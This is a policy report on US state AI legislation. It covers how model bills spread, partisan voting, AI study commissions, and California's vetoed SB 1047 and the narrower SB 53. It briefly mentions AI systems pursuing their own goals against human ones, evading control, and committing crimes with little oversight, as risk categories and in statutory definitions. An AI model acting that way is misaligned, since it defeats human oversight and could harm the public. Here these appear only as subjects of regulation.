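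The AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 federal bill, followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but left out its part on data security. The Workday results largely confirmed an investigation by the news site The Record, which had linked the company's draft to six state bills. Pham and colleagues added an Oklahoma bill, but one bill on The Record's list, an earlier Connecticut bill also numbered SB 2, fell below their threshold. They suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches in 2025. The 2025 figure covers only part of the year, although most legislators introduce their bills early in the year.

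Matching text can't show who copied whom. ALEC completed its text in August 2024, after most legislatures had finished for the year, yet two of the four similar bills date from 2024. In those two cases, ALEC may have borrowed from a state.

Even so, Hansen and colleagues' results suggest that model bills have influence where they exist. States were more likely to adopt policies that had a model bill, and the resulting laws scored about nine points higher for similarity. More professional legislatures made more changes with or without a model bill.

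Legislators also share ideas without a company or advocacy group supplying the text. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind SB 2, helped lead the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group convened by the Future of Privacy Forum with members from more than 40 states. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, also took part. The group's discussions probably help explain why Colorado's law and bills in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas had so much in common.

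A search for copies of three published drafts would miss this kind of borrowing. An event-history model could give misleading results, because if legislators from several states had worked out an approach together, the first state to act would seem to have persuaded the rest. Shared drafting also lets companies prepare one set of objections and use it in every state where the text appears.

### Growing partisanship

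If party control now shapes how policy spreads between states, the future of AI bills depends partly on whether the parties disagree about them. Parinandi and colleagues examined more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Party-line voting was low at first but grew faster than on other subjects, and by 2022 it was above the average for all bills. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, but there was no clear division over bills to promote the AI industry.

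*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines case studies from the same years with a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI without waiting. The parties did not differ significantly on this, but they disagreed over methods. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building government capacity and expertise in AI. These percentages are rough, because only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and none were from California or Texas.

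The case studies show how this disagreement changes a bill. In 2019, an Idaho Republican proposed rules for software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed whether such bias existed and whether anyone could test for it. The sponsor then emphasized transparency, and legislators removed the proof requirement but kept public access to the records behind the software. The amended bill passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft and amend it.

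Illinois legislators began with a light requirement for employers and then tried to add to it. A 2019 law, passed with bipartisan support, required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. In 2021, legislators proposed that employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews should report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the proposal, even though it contained no enforcement provisions.

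In Colorado, the party split on AI bills varied with the subject and the witnesses. Ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposite sides on a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican support. Six academics spoke or wrote in its favor, and only two witnesses opposed it. The bills differed in too many ways to attribute the Republican votes to the academics.

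Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus." Republicans may have accepted notice requirements because they cost businesses little and implied that using AI was acceptable, and Democrats because nothing stronger would pass. If so, a sponsor who needs votes from both parties has a reason to remove audits, proof requirements and new agency powers but keep disclosure. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they couldn't measure how often partisan opposition kept a bill from passing.

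They also expected bipartisan support to become harder to win as AI companies organized their lobbying and legislators tied AI to older disputes, particularly over race. Frontier safety bills raise different issues, and at least one has won support from both parties. The Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which mandates outside audits.

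## When a bill becomes a study, and what follows

A sponsor who lacks the votes for a regulatory bill can sometimes get a study body approved instead. That body's report may provide the basis for a later law, or the study may just occupy legislators until they lose interest. Enough AI study bodies have now reported to allow a rough comparison of the results.

### Why legislators choose a study

Few state legislators know much about AI, and many have few technical staff. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes committees as a way for states to pool expertise before they act. The need seems real, since some committees finished their reports without defining AI, and Oregon's committee had the job of producing definitions that later bills could use.

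Studies also cost little and are easy to agree on because they impose no requirements on companies. Denford and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the high success rate of their governance category, which includes study commissions. Delay can also appeal to a bill's opponents and to legislators who would like another state to go first. The Kansas Health Institute (2026), which compared 16 bills on AI study bodies, lists a 2025 Hawaii bill that would give an advisory council until the end of 2027 to deliver its final report.

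Politicians also have an electoral motive. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward subjects off the agenda or "pass the buck" to someone else. In a Brookings paper on the same idea, Weaver (2013) describes handing decisions to non-elected bodies as one way to escape deadlock, though a flawed one.

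A strict AI bill fits this account well. Legislators risk blame for supporting it if an employer leaves the state, and for opposing it if an AI system later harms someone. Voting for a study avoids both risks, at least until the report is published.

Some evidence suggests that the public accepts a commission in place of direct action. In *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, Miller and Reeves (2017) ran four survey experiments comparing presidents who acted directly with presidents who created a commission. They found no significant difference in approval, and respondents didn't think that policies from commissions would work better. A politician may therefore get as much credit for creating a commission as for making a decision. The experiments concerned presidents, and voters pay much less attention to state legislators, so any effect on approval could be even smaller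 for a state AI bill.

Legislators seldom admit that they want to avoid blame, so the best available evidence of their motives is often what they cut from a bill and what they kept.

### New Hampshire's SB 657

New Hampshire's Senate Bill 657 went through three very different versions in four months. As introduced in January 2026, the New Hampshire General Court's *SB 657-FN* (2026) contained three main provisions:

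- a full-time analyst in the state's justice department, who would monitor AI and investigate possible violations of consumer protection law
- a right for injured people to sue over deceptive uses of AI, for their actual losses or for $1,000 to $10,000 per violation, with higher awards for knowing or reckless violations
- an 11-member commission that would study AI's effects on work, education, health care, consumers and elections, and report every year

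The right to sue covered deception in commerce, employment, politics and legal proceedings. But it exempted the developers of any technology used to create the deceptive content, so it would have put little pressure on companies that build AI models.

State officials estimated the cost at $400,000 to $900,000 a year. The courts accounted for $250,000 to $750,000 of this because they expected a new, complicated type of case. The analyst would have cost about $125,000 in the first year. The justice department said it could take part in the commission at no extra cost.

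On March 26, the New Hampshire Senate adopted an amendment that its Judiciary Committee had recommended by 3 votes to 1. The amendment kept the language on the study commission almost word for word and removed everything else, and the estimated cost fell to zero.

Cost probably influenced the committee, but it doesn't fully explain the cuts. Removing only the right to sue would have cut most of the cost. The committee also removed the analyst, so it either wanted no new spending or objected to the oversight itself.

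The House then removed the commission too. According to the New Hampshire General Court, the House version assigned an existing technology council to advise on state agencies' use of AI and allowed the state's technology commissioner to set up a technical committee on the subject. It also required the commissioner to publish a list of every AI system that executive agencies used, noting which ones helped decide people's rights or benefits. A yearly report would cover compliance, savings and privacy incidents. None of this applied to private companies, but the public list imposed a duty on the state government that the Senate's version had not.

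The House rewrite had broad support, with committee votes of 18 to 0 and 23 to 0, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket for *SB657-FN* (2026). The House passed it on May 14. A week later the Senate rejected the House's changes, and the docket lists no conference committee. The bill died even though legislators had removed every duty on private parties and all of the estimated cost.

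HB 1725, a broader bill on the regulation of AI technologies, had failed sooner. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1725 (2026) Detail* (2026) records a warning from the state's technology department that it couldn't absorb any new expense and that full implementation would need a statewide body for AI oversight and enforcement. A House committee opposed the bill 16 to 0, and the House killed it on February 19, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1725* (2026). SB 657 lasted three months longer, possibly the only benefit of turning it into a study.

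### One idea with three outcomes

In 2026, California, Connecticut and Virginia all considered giving official status to independent verification organizations, and each proceeded differently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting laws.

California's SB 813 lets organizations that assess AI apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official status by showing that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want the status must be designated by 2028. The law doesn't require any company to have its AI assessed. Connecticut's HB 5222, a law on many subjects that passed in May, started a pilot in which the state can choose up to five organizations to assess AI systems against state standards. Virginia, whose governor had vetoed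 a bill on high-risk AI decisions in 2025, asked a legislative commission whether such organizations would be feasible and useful.

The Virginia Senate replaced the licensing plan in HB 797 with a study. The plan put no duty on AI companies, which could choose whether to be assessed, so Virginia gave up a proposed public institution but no mandatory test of AI systems. The practical difference between Virginia's study and California's law is smaller than it sounds, because a developer in either state can decline an assessment.

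There is a good argument for studying this idea first. Kalkar and colleagues argue that political support for verification organizations has grown faster than knowledge of how to design them. Existing evaluators often depend on AI developers for access to models, and sometimes for payment, and developers have given them very little time. If a state approved evaluators before solving these problems, its endorsement could make a weak assessment look reliable. Several of these researchers work for organizations concerned with AI evaluation and may gain from growing demand for it, though their warnings would slow that growth.

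A feasibility study can compare funding models and examine how other industries handle audits, but it can't show whether companies will volunteer, how much information they will share, or whether an evaluator will publish findings that embarrass them. Connecticut's pilot could provide evidence on all three. Virginia's commission had to judge the idea before either Connecticut's or California's scheme could produce much evidence, because its deadline was November 1, 2026, less than six months after Connecticut passed its law and well before California's 2028 date.

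### Do commissions bury proposals or prepare them?

Most research on this question concerns presidential commissions. Democracy Journal's *In Defense of Blue Ribbon Commissions* disputes the cynical view that officials use commissions to deflect pressure and that reform seldom follows. A famous case that fits the cynical view is the Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson created after the urban riots of 1967. Its report blamed white institutions for the conditions in Black neighborhoods and sold more than two million copies, but according to The Wilson Quarterly (2011), it led to no significant changes in policy.

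The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in 2004 that avoiding blame is only one of several purposes commissions serve. Some try to win public support for a policy, some give officials new information, and some try to bring rival interests to an agreement. An AI task force could do any of these. A group of technical experts might supply information, while one that includes both software companies and civil rights groups is better suited to finding a compromise. Judging every study by whether a law followed would therefore miss some of what legislators wanted from it.

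There is also evidence that commissions produce results. In the Democracy Journal essay, the political scientist Jordan Tama, drawing on research into more than 50 national security commissions, credits such commissions with hastening the withdrawal of American troops from Lebanon and prompting the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. The Heritage Foundation's *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission* reports that more than two-thirds of the commissions appointed between 1948 and 1973 had at least one main recommendation adopted. It also reports that Congress passed over 80% of the laws presidents proposed on a commission's advice, compared with 46% of all presidential domestic proposals.

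Those figures probably exaggerate the influence of commissions. One adopted recommendation is a low bar, because a report can contain dozens. Presidents also choose which recommendations to send to Congress, and are likely to choose ones that can pass. The Heritage paper argued for creating a commission. Tama's examples come from national security, where a president can often act without new legislation, as Reagan did in Lebanon, but duties that a state task force recommends for AI companies need a majority in two chambers.

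A commission can also go further than its creator intended. The Kerner report embarrassed President Johnson because it implied that his social programs were not working. Legislators who want to bury a proposal therefore have a reason to control a study body's membership, subject and deadline.

### Who sits on AI study bodies, and what they can do

The Kansas Health Institute's comparison of 16 bills from 12 states and Guam shows how much these choices vary. It lists four bills as enacted, six as pending in February 2026 and six as failed, although the contents of one failed Virginia bill had moved into another bill that became law. The table shows the four enacted bills.

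| Study body | Members | What it must examine | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam task force | 11 voting members from the legislature, government, private sector and elsewhere | Rules for government and private AI, including ways to enforce them | Draft framework within 12 months of the first meeting and final version within 20 |
| Maryland workgroup | Legislators, officials, industry, academics, and civil rights and consumer groups | High-stakes decisions, duties of developers and deployers, and the attorney general's powers | Yearly, from July 1, 2026 |
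| Mississippi task force | Two legislators and five officials with votes; outside advisers without votes | Testing, liability, bias, privacy and government use | Yearly by December 1, until it dissolves at the end of 2027 |
| West Virginia task force | Officials and industry representatives with votes; two legislators without votes | A definition of AI, the choice of an agency to oversee it, schools and jobs | Yearly by July 1, through 2027 |

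None of these four bodies can make or enforce rules. Neither can the other bodies in the comparison, except possibly Connecticut's task force, whose powers the bill didn't specify. Guam's task force has "regulatory" in its name but can only recommend a framework for others to enact. Mississippi's can draft changes to state law, which might save a future sponsor some work.

Maryland's workgroup has the mandate closest to a high-risk decision bill. It must consider the subjects such a bill would cover, including developers' duties and who should enforce the rules, so its report could become the outline of a bill. West Virginia's task force has a less direct route to regulating companies because it must also deal with school policies and the government's own use of AI.

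A deadline helps only if legislators create the study group in time. Alaska's resolution called for a task force that would report by January 31, 2026, and end on February 2, but the resolution was still pending on February 13.

A task force's membership can tilt its study toward one side. Consumer Reports' *CR AI Policy Tracker* (2024) analyzed AI task-force bills and found that legislators reserved more seats for industry than for public interest groups. The analysis excluded academics, government representatives and experts whose affiliation was unclear. Migineishvili and colleagues found a similar imbalance among the people New Jersey's task force consulted. Of 35 outside participants, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Companies have knowledge that a state needs, but they also have an interest in the task force's recommendations.

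### What the committees reported

Migineishvili and colleagues searched the executive and legislative branches of all 50 states for AI committees. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published at least one report. They then read those reports, which ranged from 5 to 100 pages.

The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine fields, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. Across the 18 reports, a field could score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The reports discussed AI's benefits for farming but mentioned no risks there. Across all fields and states, the difference between benefit and risk scores was statistically significant.

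The scores measure attention, and a report can discuss a benefit at length without exaggerating it. The committees' missions may explain part of the gap. Fifteen of the 18 aimed for responsible governance, but 11 also aimed to promote economic growth and 10 to improve government operations. A committee that must find uses for AI in state agencies will naturally write about its benefits.

The researchers also compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks drawn from 65 research documents. The table shows some of the results.

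| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The 16% figure fits three of the 18 reports. Elsewhere the paper gives 13%, which doesn't match any whole number of reports. The comparison also favors the research documents, because the repository's creators chose them for their focus on classifying risks.

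Even so, the reports gave much more support to high-risk decision bills than to frontier safety bills. Discrimination and unexplained decisions appeared in at least half of them, while catastrophic risk rarely appeared. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, and several dealt mainly with government use of AI or with employment, so their authors may have had little reason to consider the most capable models.

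Many committees recommended more study. Connecticut's working group proposed a permanent advisory committee. Georgia's Senate committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, but didn't specify which laws. Other proposals were more concrete, such as the Texas advisory council's suggestion of mandatory risk assessments when public bodies or companies use high-risk AI. Illinois's task force recommended assessments at the start of a system's life and regularly afterward.

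Migineishvili and colleagues also write that states with AI committees are more likely to pass consumer protection laws, and they attribute this finding to Parinandi and colleagues. The earlier study doesn't support it. Its committee variable recorded whether an individual legislator sat on the committee handling a particular bill. Members of that committee were more likely to vote for consumer protection bills on AI. This result is about how legislators vote on bills that reach the floor, so it can't show whether having a commission that studies AI makes a state more likely to pass such laws.

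The researchers' separate analysis of which states pass AI laws did not include a variable for study committees. Even if a future study found that states with committees were more likely to pass AI laws, the committees might have had no influence. Legislators who already care about AI are more likely both to create a committee and to pass a law.

### Laws after the reports

Texas is the clearest example of a study soon followed by a law. Its council dates from 2023 and reported in 2024, shortly before the 2025 legislative session. The governor signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 149, on June 22, 2025, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). But the bill became easier on companies before it passed, even though the council had recommended rules for them. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* reports that the original version banned all use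 of AI for "social scoring", which assigns people a value based on their behavior, while the revised version banned only government use.

Illinois also acted within two sessions, but the link between its study and its law is weaker. Its task force reported in 2024, and SB 315 became law in 2026. The task force studied generative AI in schools, public services and employment, as well as its effects on consumer privacy and civil rights. SB 315 deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models and closely follows California's law. Both the report and SB 315 call for risk assessments, but that proposal is too common to show that the report led to the law. California's law, SB 53, passed a few months after an expert working group on frontier models reported to the governor.

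Connecticut's working group was asked to advise on the state government's own use of AI, and its 2024 report didn't settle the dispute over regulating companies. MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) reports that in early 2025 Governor Ned Lamont resisted Senator James Maroney's second attempt at a broad consumer protection bill. The bill, SB 2, died that year. The law containing the verification pilot passed two years after the working group's report.

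Vermont has studied AI the longest. Legislators created a task force in 2018, and its 2020 report advised against new AI-specific regulations at that time. On May 18, 2026, the governor signed an act that postpones the end date of a later body, the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, to 2030. The act also includes a request for reasons to postpone that date again or remove it (Vermont Legislature, 2026). The extension could be a sensible way to keep expert advice available as the technology changes or a way to put off decisions indefinitely, and the act's text is consistent with both.

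A study body can also follow a law. In Colorado, a task force reported in 2025 on problems with the AI law the state had passed in 2024, and asked for a more precise definition of the decisions it covered. A body that is fixing an existing law has a narrower job than one that must decide whether to regulate at all, and its recommendations are easier to turn into amendments.

In Texas and California, the study bodies that came shortly before a law made recommendations about private companies, and they reported just before or during a session in which legislators were ready to act. A wide mandate wasn't essential, because Texas created its council to study state agencies' use of AI, much the same task that Connecticut gave its group. Vermont's task force recommended no new rules. Good timing and recommendations that cover companies probably help, but there are too few states to tell how much.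 The timing may also reflect a legislature that already intended to pass a law and asked for a report in time for its session. A study isn't a necessary step, since New York passed the RAISE Act and isn't among the 18 states in which Migineishvili and colleagues found a published committee report.

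## California's vetoed safety bill and the narrower law that followed

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI models by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. Between the veto and the signing, a group of experts reported on frontier models at Newsom's request. The drafts, the veto message, the report and the law are all public, so readers can trace what the report changed.

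### SB 1047 from February to June 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and legislators amended it at least nine times in less than seven months. The original bill centered on a "positive safety determination", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A developer would make this determination if it reasonably believed that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

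The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". A developer that didn't claim the exemption had to meet ten requirements before training a model, including cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" of safety. Each year, a senior officer would have to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Another clause, aimed more at competition than at catastrophic risk, required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

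This version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well on general benchmarks as a 2024 model of that size. By June, legislators had replaced the performance test with a cost test, so a model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The change reassured startups, but a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally capable model could now avoid being covered.

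The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made it stricter in some ways. Its amendments abolished the exemption and, from 2028, required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, according to the committee's analysis for a June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The analysis called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

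### The August amendments

On August 15, Wiener announced a larger set of changes in response to advice from industry and others. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the April version with the text the Legislature sent to Newsom. Some of the differences date from before August.

| Subject | April 2024 | Final text |
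|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance against hazardous capabilities or critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Training and release | Neither allowed while an unreasonable risk remains | No use or release at an unreasonable risk, but no ban on training |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Same duty, for copies the developer controls |
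| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Checks by compute providers | Identity, payment and purpose of customers able to train a covered model | Largely the same |
| Safety incidents | Report to the Frontier Model Division within 72 hours | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which approves an agency's updates to the thresholds |
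| Penalties in attorney general suits | Up to 10% of development cost, then up to 30% for later violations | The same percentages of computing cost, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations | Protection for reporting violations or an unreasonable risk |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | State hires consultants to create it | A consortium designs it, if the legislature provides money |

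"Critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or conduct by a model, acting with little human oversight, that would be a crime if a person did it.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably made the biggest difference to developers' daily work. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says that "reasonable assurance" likely demanded more of developers, but that courts have applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years. The change probably meant less rigor and more legal certainty.

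The amendments also reduced what the attorney general could do before a disaster. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a catastrophe had occurred, a change suggested by the AI company Anthropic. The final text left the state somewhat more power than that. It reserved the large penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but listed court orders among the remedies for any violation.

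Wiener also gave up the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury and the pricing rules. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model would have no duties, a concession to developers who build on openly released models. Other changes made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, and by having a state agency write binding rules for auditors. Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support, but the agency's power was one of its remaining concerns, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

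The concessions didn't produce a consensus. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate, which had passed the stronger version almost unanimously, approved the weaker one 30 to 9.

### The veto and the replies

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that computing power and cost were poor measures of danger. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

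Despite his veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress failed to act.

Wiener replied the same day that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That was a fair description, since covering small models would broaden the bill and exempting basic functions would narrow it. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while legislators could still amend the text.

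Among the sponsors, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action also blamed the influence of a rich technology industry, and Calvin called the delay a gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom, and its president said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

Newsom objected that the bill overlooked smaller models and didn't consider where people use a model. The April version partly addressed the first objection with a performance test, which legislators had removed by June. That test relied on general benchmarks, so it would still have missed some narrow models, such as one built for biology. The law Newsom signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold and doesn't consider where people use a model either, so the two objections can't fully explain the veto. They may have mattered more for a bill that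 imposed a duty of care and a release ban than for a law that mainly required disclosure.

### The working group's report

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three people to lead a study of frontier models, which required no legislation: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The study's published list of leaders, advisers and writers shows a university or research institute affiliation for everyone, whereas many state task forces reserve seats for industry.

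The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and released its final report on June 17. The timing suited Newsom because Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the report as an answer to the proposed moratorium.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which government draws on companies' expertise but has someone else check their safety claims. It neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. Its argument rested partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies, which documented the risks of climate change internally. The report did not suggest that AI companies had the same motives, but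 it concluded that the public shouldn't depend on a company's own account of its risks.

They also addressed what an international scientific report on AI safety had called an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, it may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues proposed laws that would themselves produce evidence:

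- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose more about how they acquire data, secure their models, test them before release and track their effects afterward.
- **Third-party assessment.** Outside evaluators would examine models and safety claims, with a "safe harbor" that protects them from legal action for doing so.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers would have to report harmful events, and users could report them voluntarily.
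- **Whistleblower protection.** The law could protect employees who report dangerous conduct in good faith, even when that conduct isn't illegal.

The report called thresholds based on measures such as computing power imperfect but necessary. It urged the state to include ways to change both the numbers and the measures.

The report also supplied some of the evidence that Newsom had said was missing. In February 2025, OpenAI rated its models a medium risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. Much of this information came from the companies, so the case for verification relied heavily on trusting them.

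The report found that developers needed less computing than before to reach a given level of performance, partly because newer models did more of their computation after training. This finding supported Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's computing threshold.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, before the working group had published a draft. At first the bill revived only two parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). That vote is little evidence of support for safety rules, because the main ones weren't yet in the bill.

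On July 9, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added transparency requirements to SB 53. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The sponsors later matched the bill's provisions to passages in the report and told legislators that SB 53 put the report's principles into practice.

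The Assembly amended the bill again on September 5. A comparison of the earlier descriptions with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text Newsom signed, shows several losses:

- The attorney general could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year.
- The July bill protected employees and contractors who revealed serious risks. The law's new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although other employees keep their rights under older labor law.
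- Incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, who still brings the lawsuits.

The third change may have been made to save money. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, had estimated that its work under the bill would cost about $2 million a year, which it said it couldn't absorb. The first two changes look more like concessions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

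The change to the definition also went against the working group's advice, because making recommendations to the legislature is a slow way to keep a threshold current. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

### What SB 53 requires

The law mainly requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, responds if it does, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single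 incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes largely unsupervised, or evading control.

The company decides what goes in its framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies could previously abandon a safety promise quietly, but now a company that breaks its current framework violates state law.

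Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers have to include little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

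SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have set a 72-hour deadline for all incidents and defined them more broadly. It would have counted the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign government stole a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer might not have to report the theft.

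The public sees even less than the state does, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

Whistleblowers have stronger legal tools. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

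For other violations, only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum is less than 0.2% of that revenue. SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect, though. Its penalties can apply when a company misses a deadline or breaks its own framework, even if nobody is in danger, whereas SB 1047's large penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

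SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audits, release ban, customer checks and Board of Frontier Models. It also blocks cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. CalCompute survived as a plan that depends on future funding.

### Did the study bury the bill or prepare a law?

The study clearly didn't stop regulation. The working group took about nine months, Wiener used its work within weeks, and Newsom signed the resulting law that September. The law's opening findings also cite the group and repeat several of its report's principles almost word for word.

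One of the report's principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and sharing information with the public as important ways to increase transparency. The matching sentence in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. Another principle describes transparency as part of a "trust-but-verify approach", and the law makes the same point about transparency without that phrase.

The law's duties likewise rely more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Large developers must describe their approach to outside assessment, but a company could apparently comply by stating that it uses very little. Legislators also didn't create the safe harbor for evaluators that the report recommended. In 2026, SB 813 offered outside assessors official status but still didn't require any company to use them.

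The report isn't to blame for everything SB 53 lacks. Bommasani and colleagues didn't advise against audits or a duty of care, and they noted that bills in New York and Illinois included yearly audits. Wiener and the Assembly probably chose the recommendations that Newsom would sign into law and that companies would resist least.

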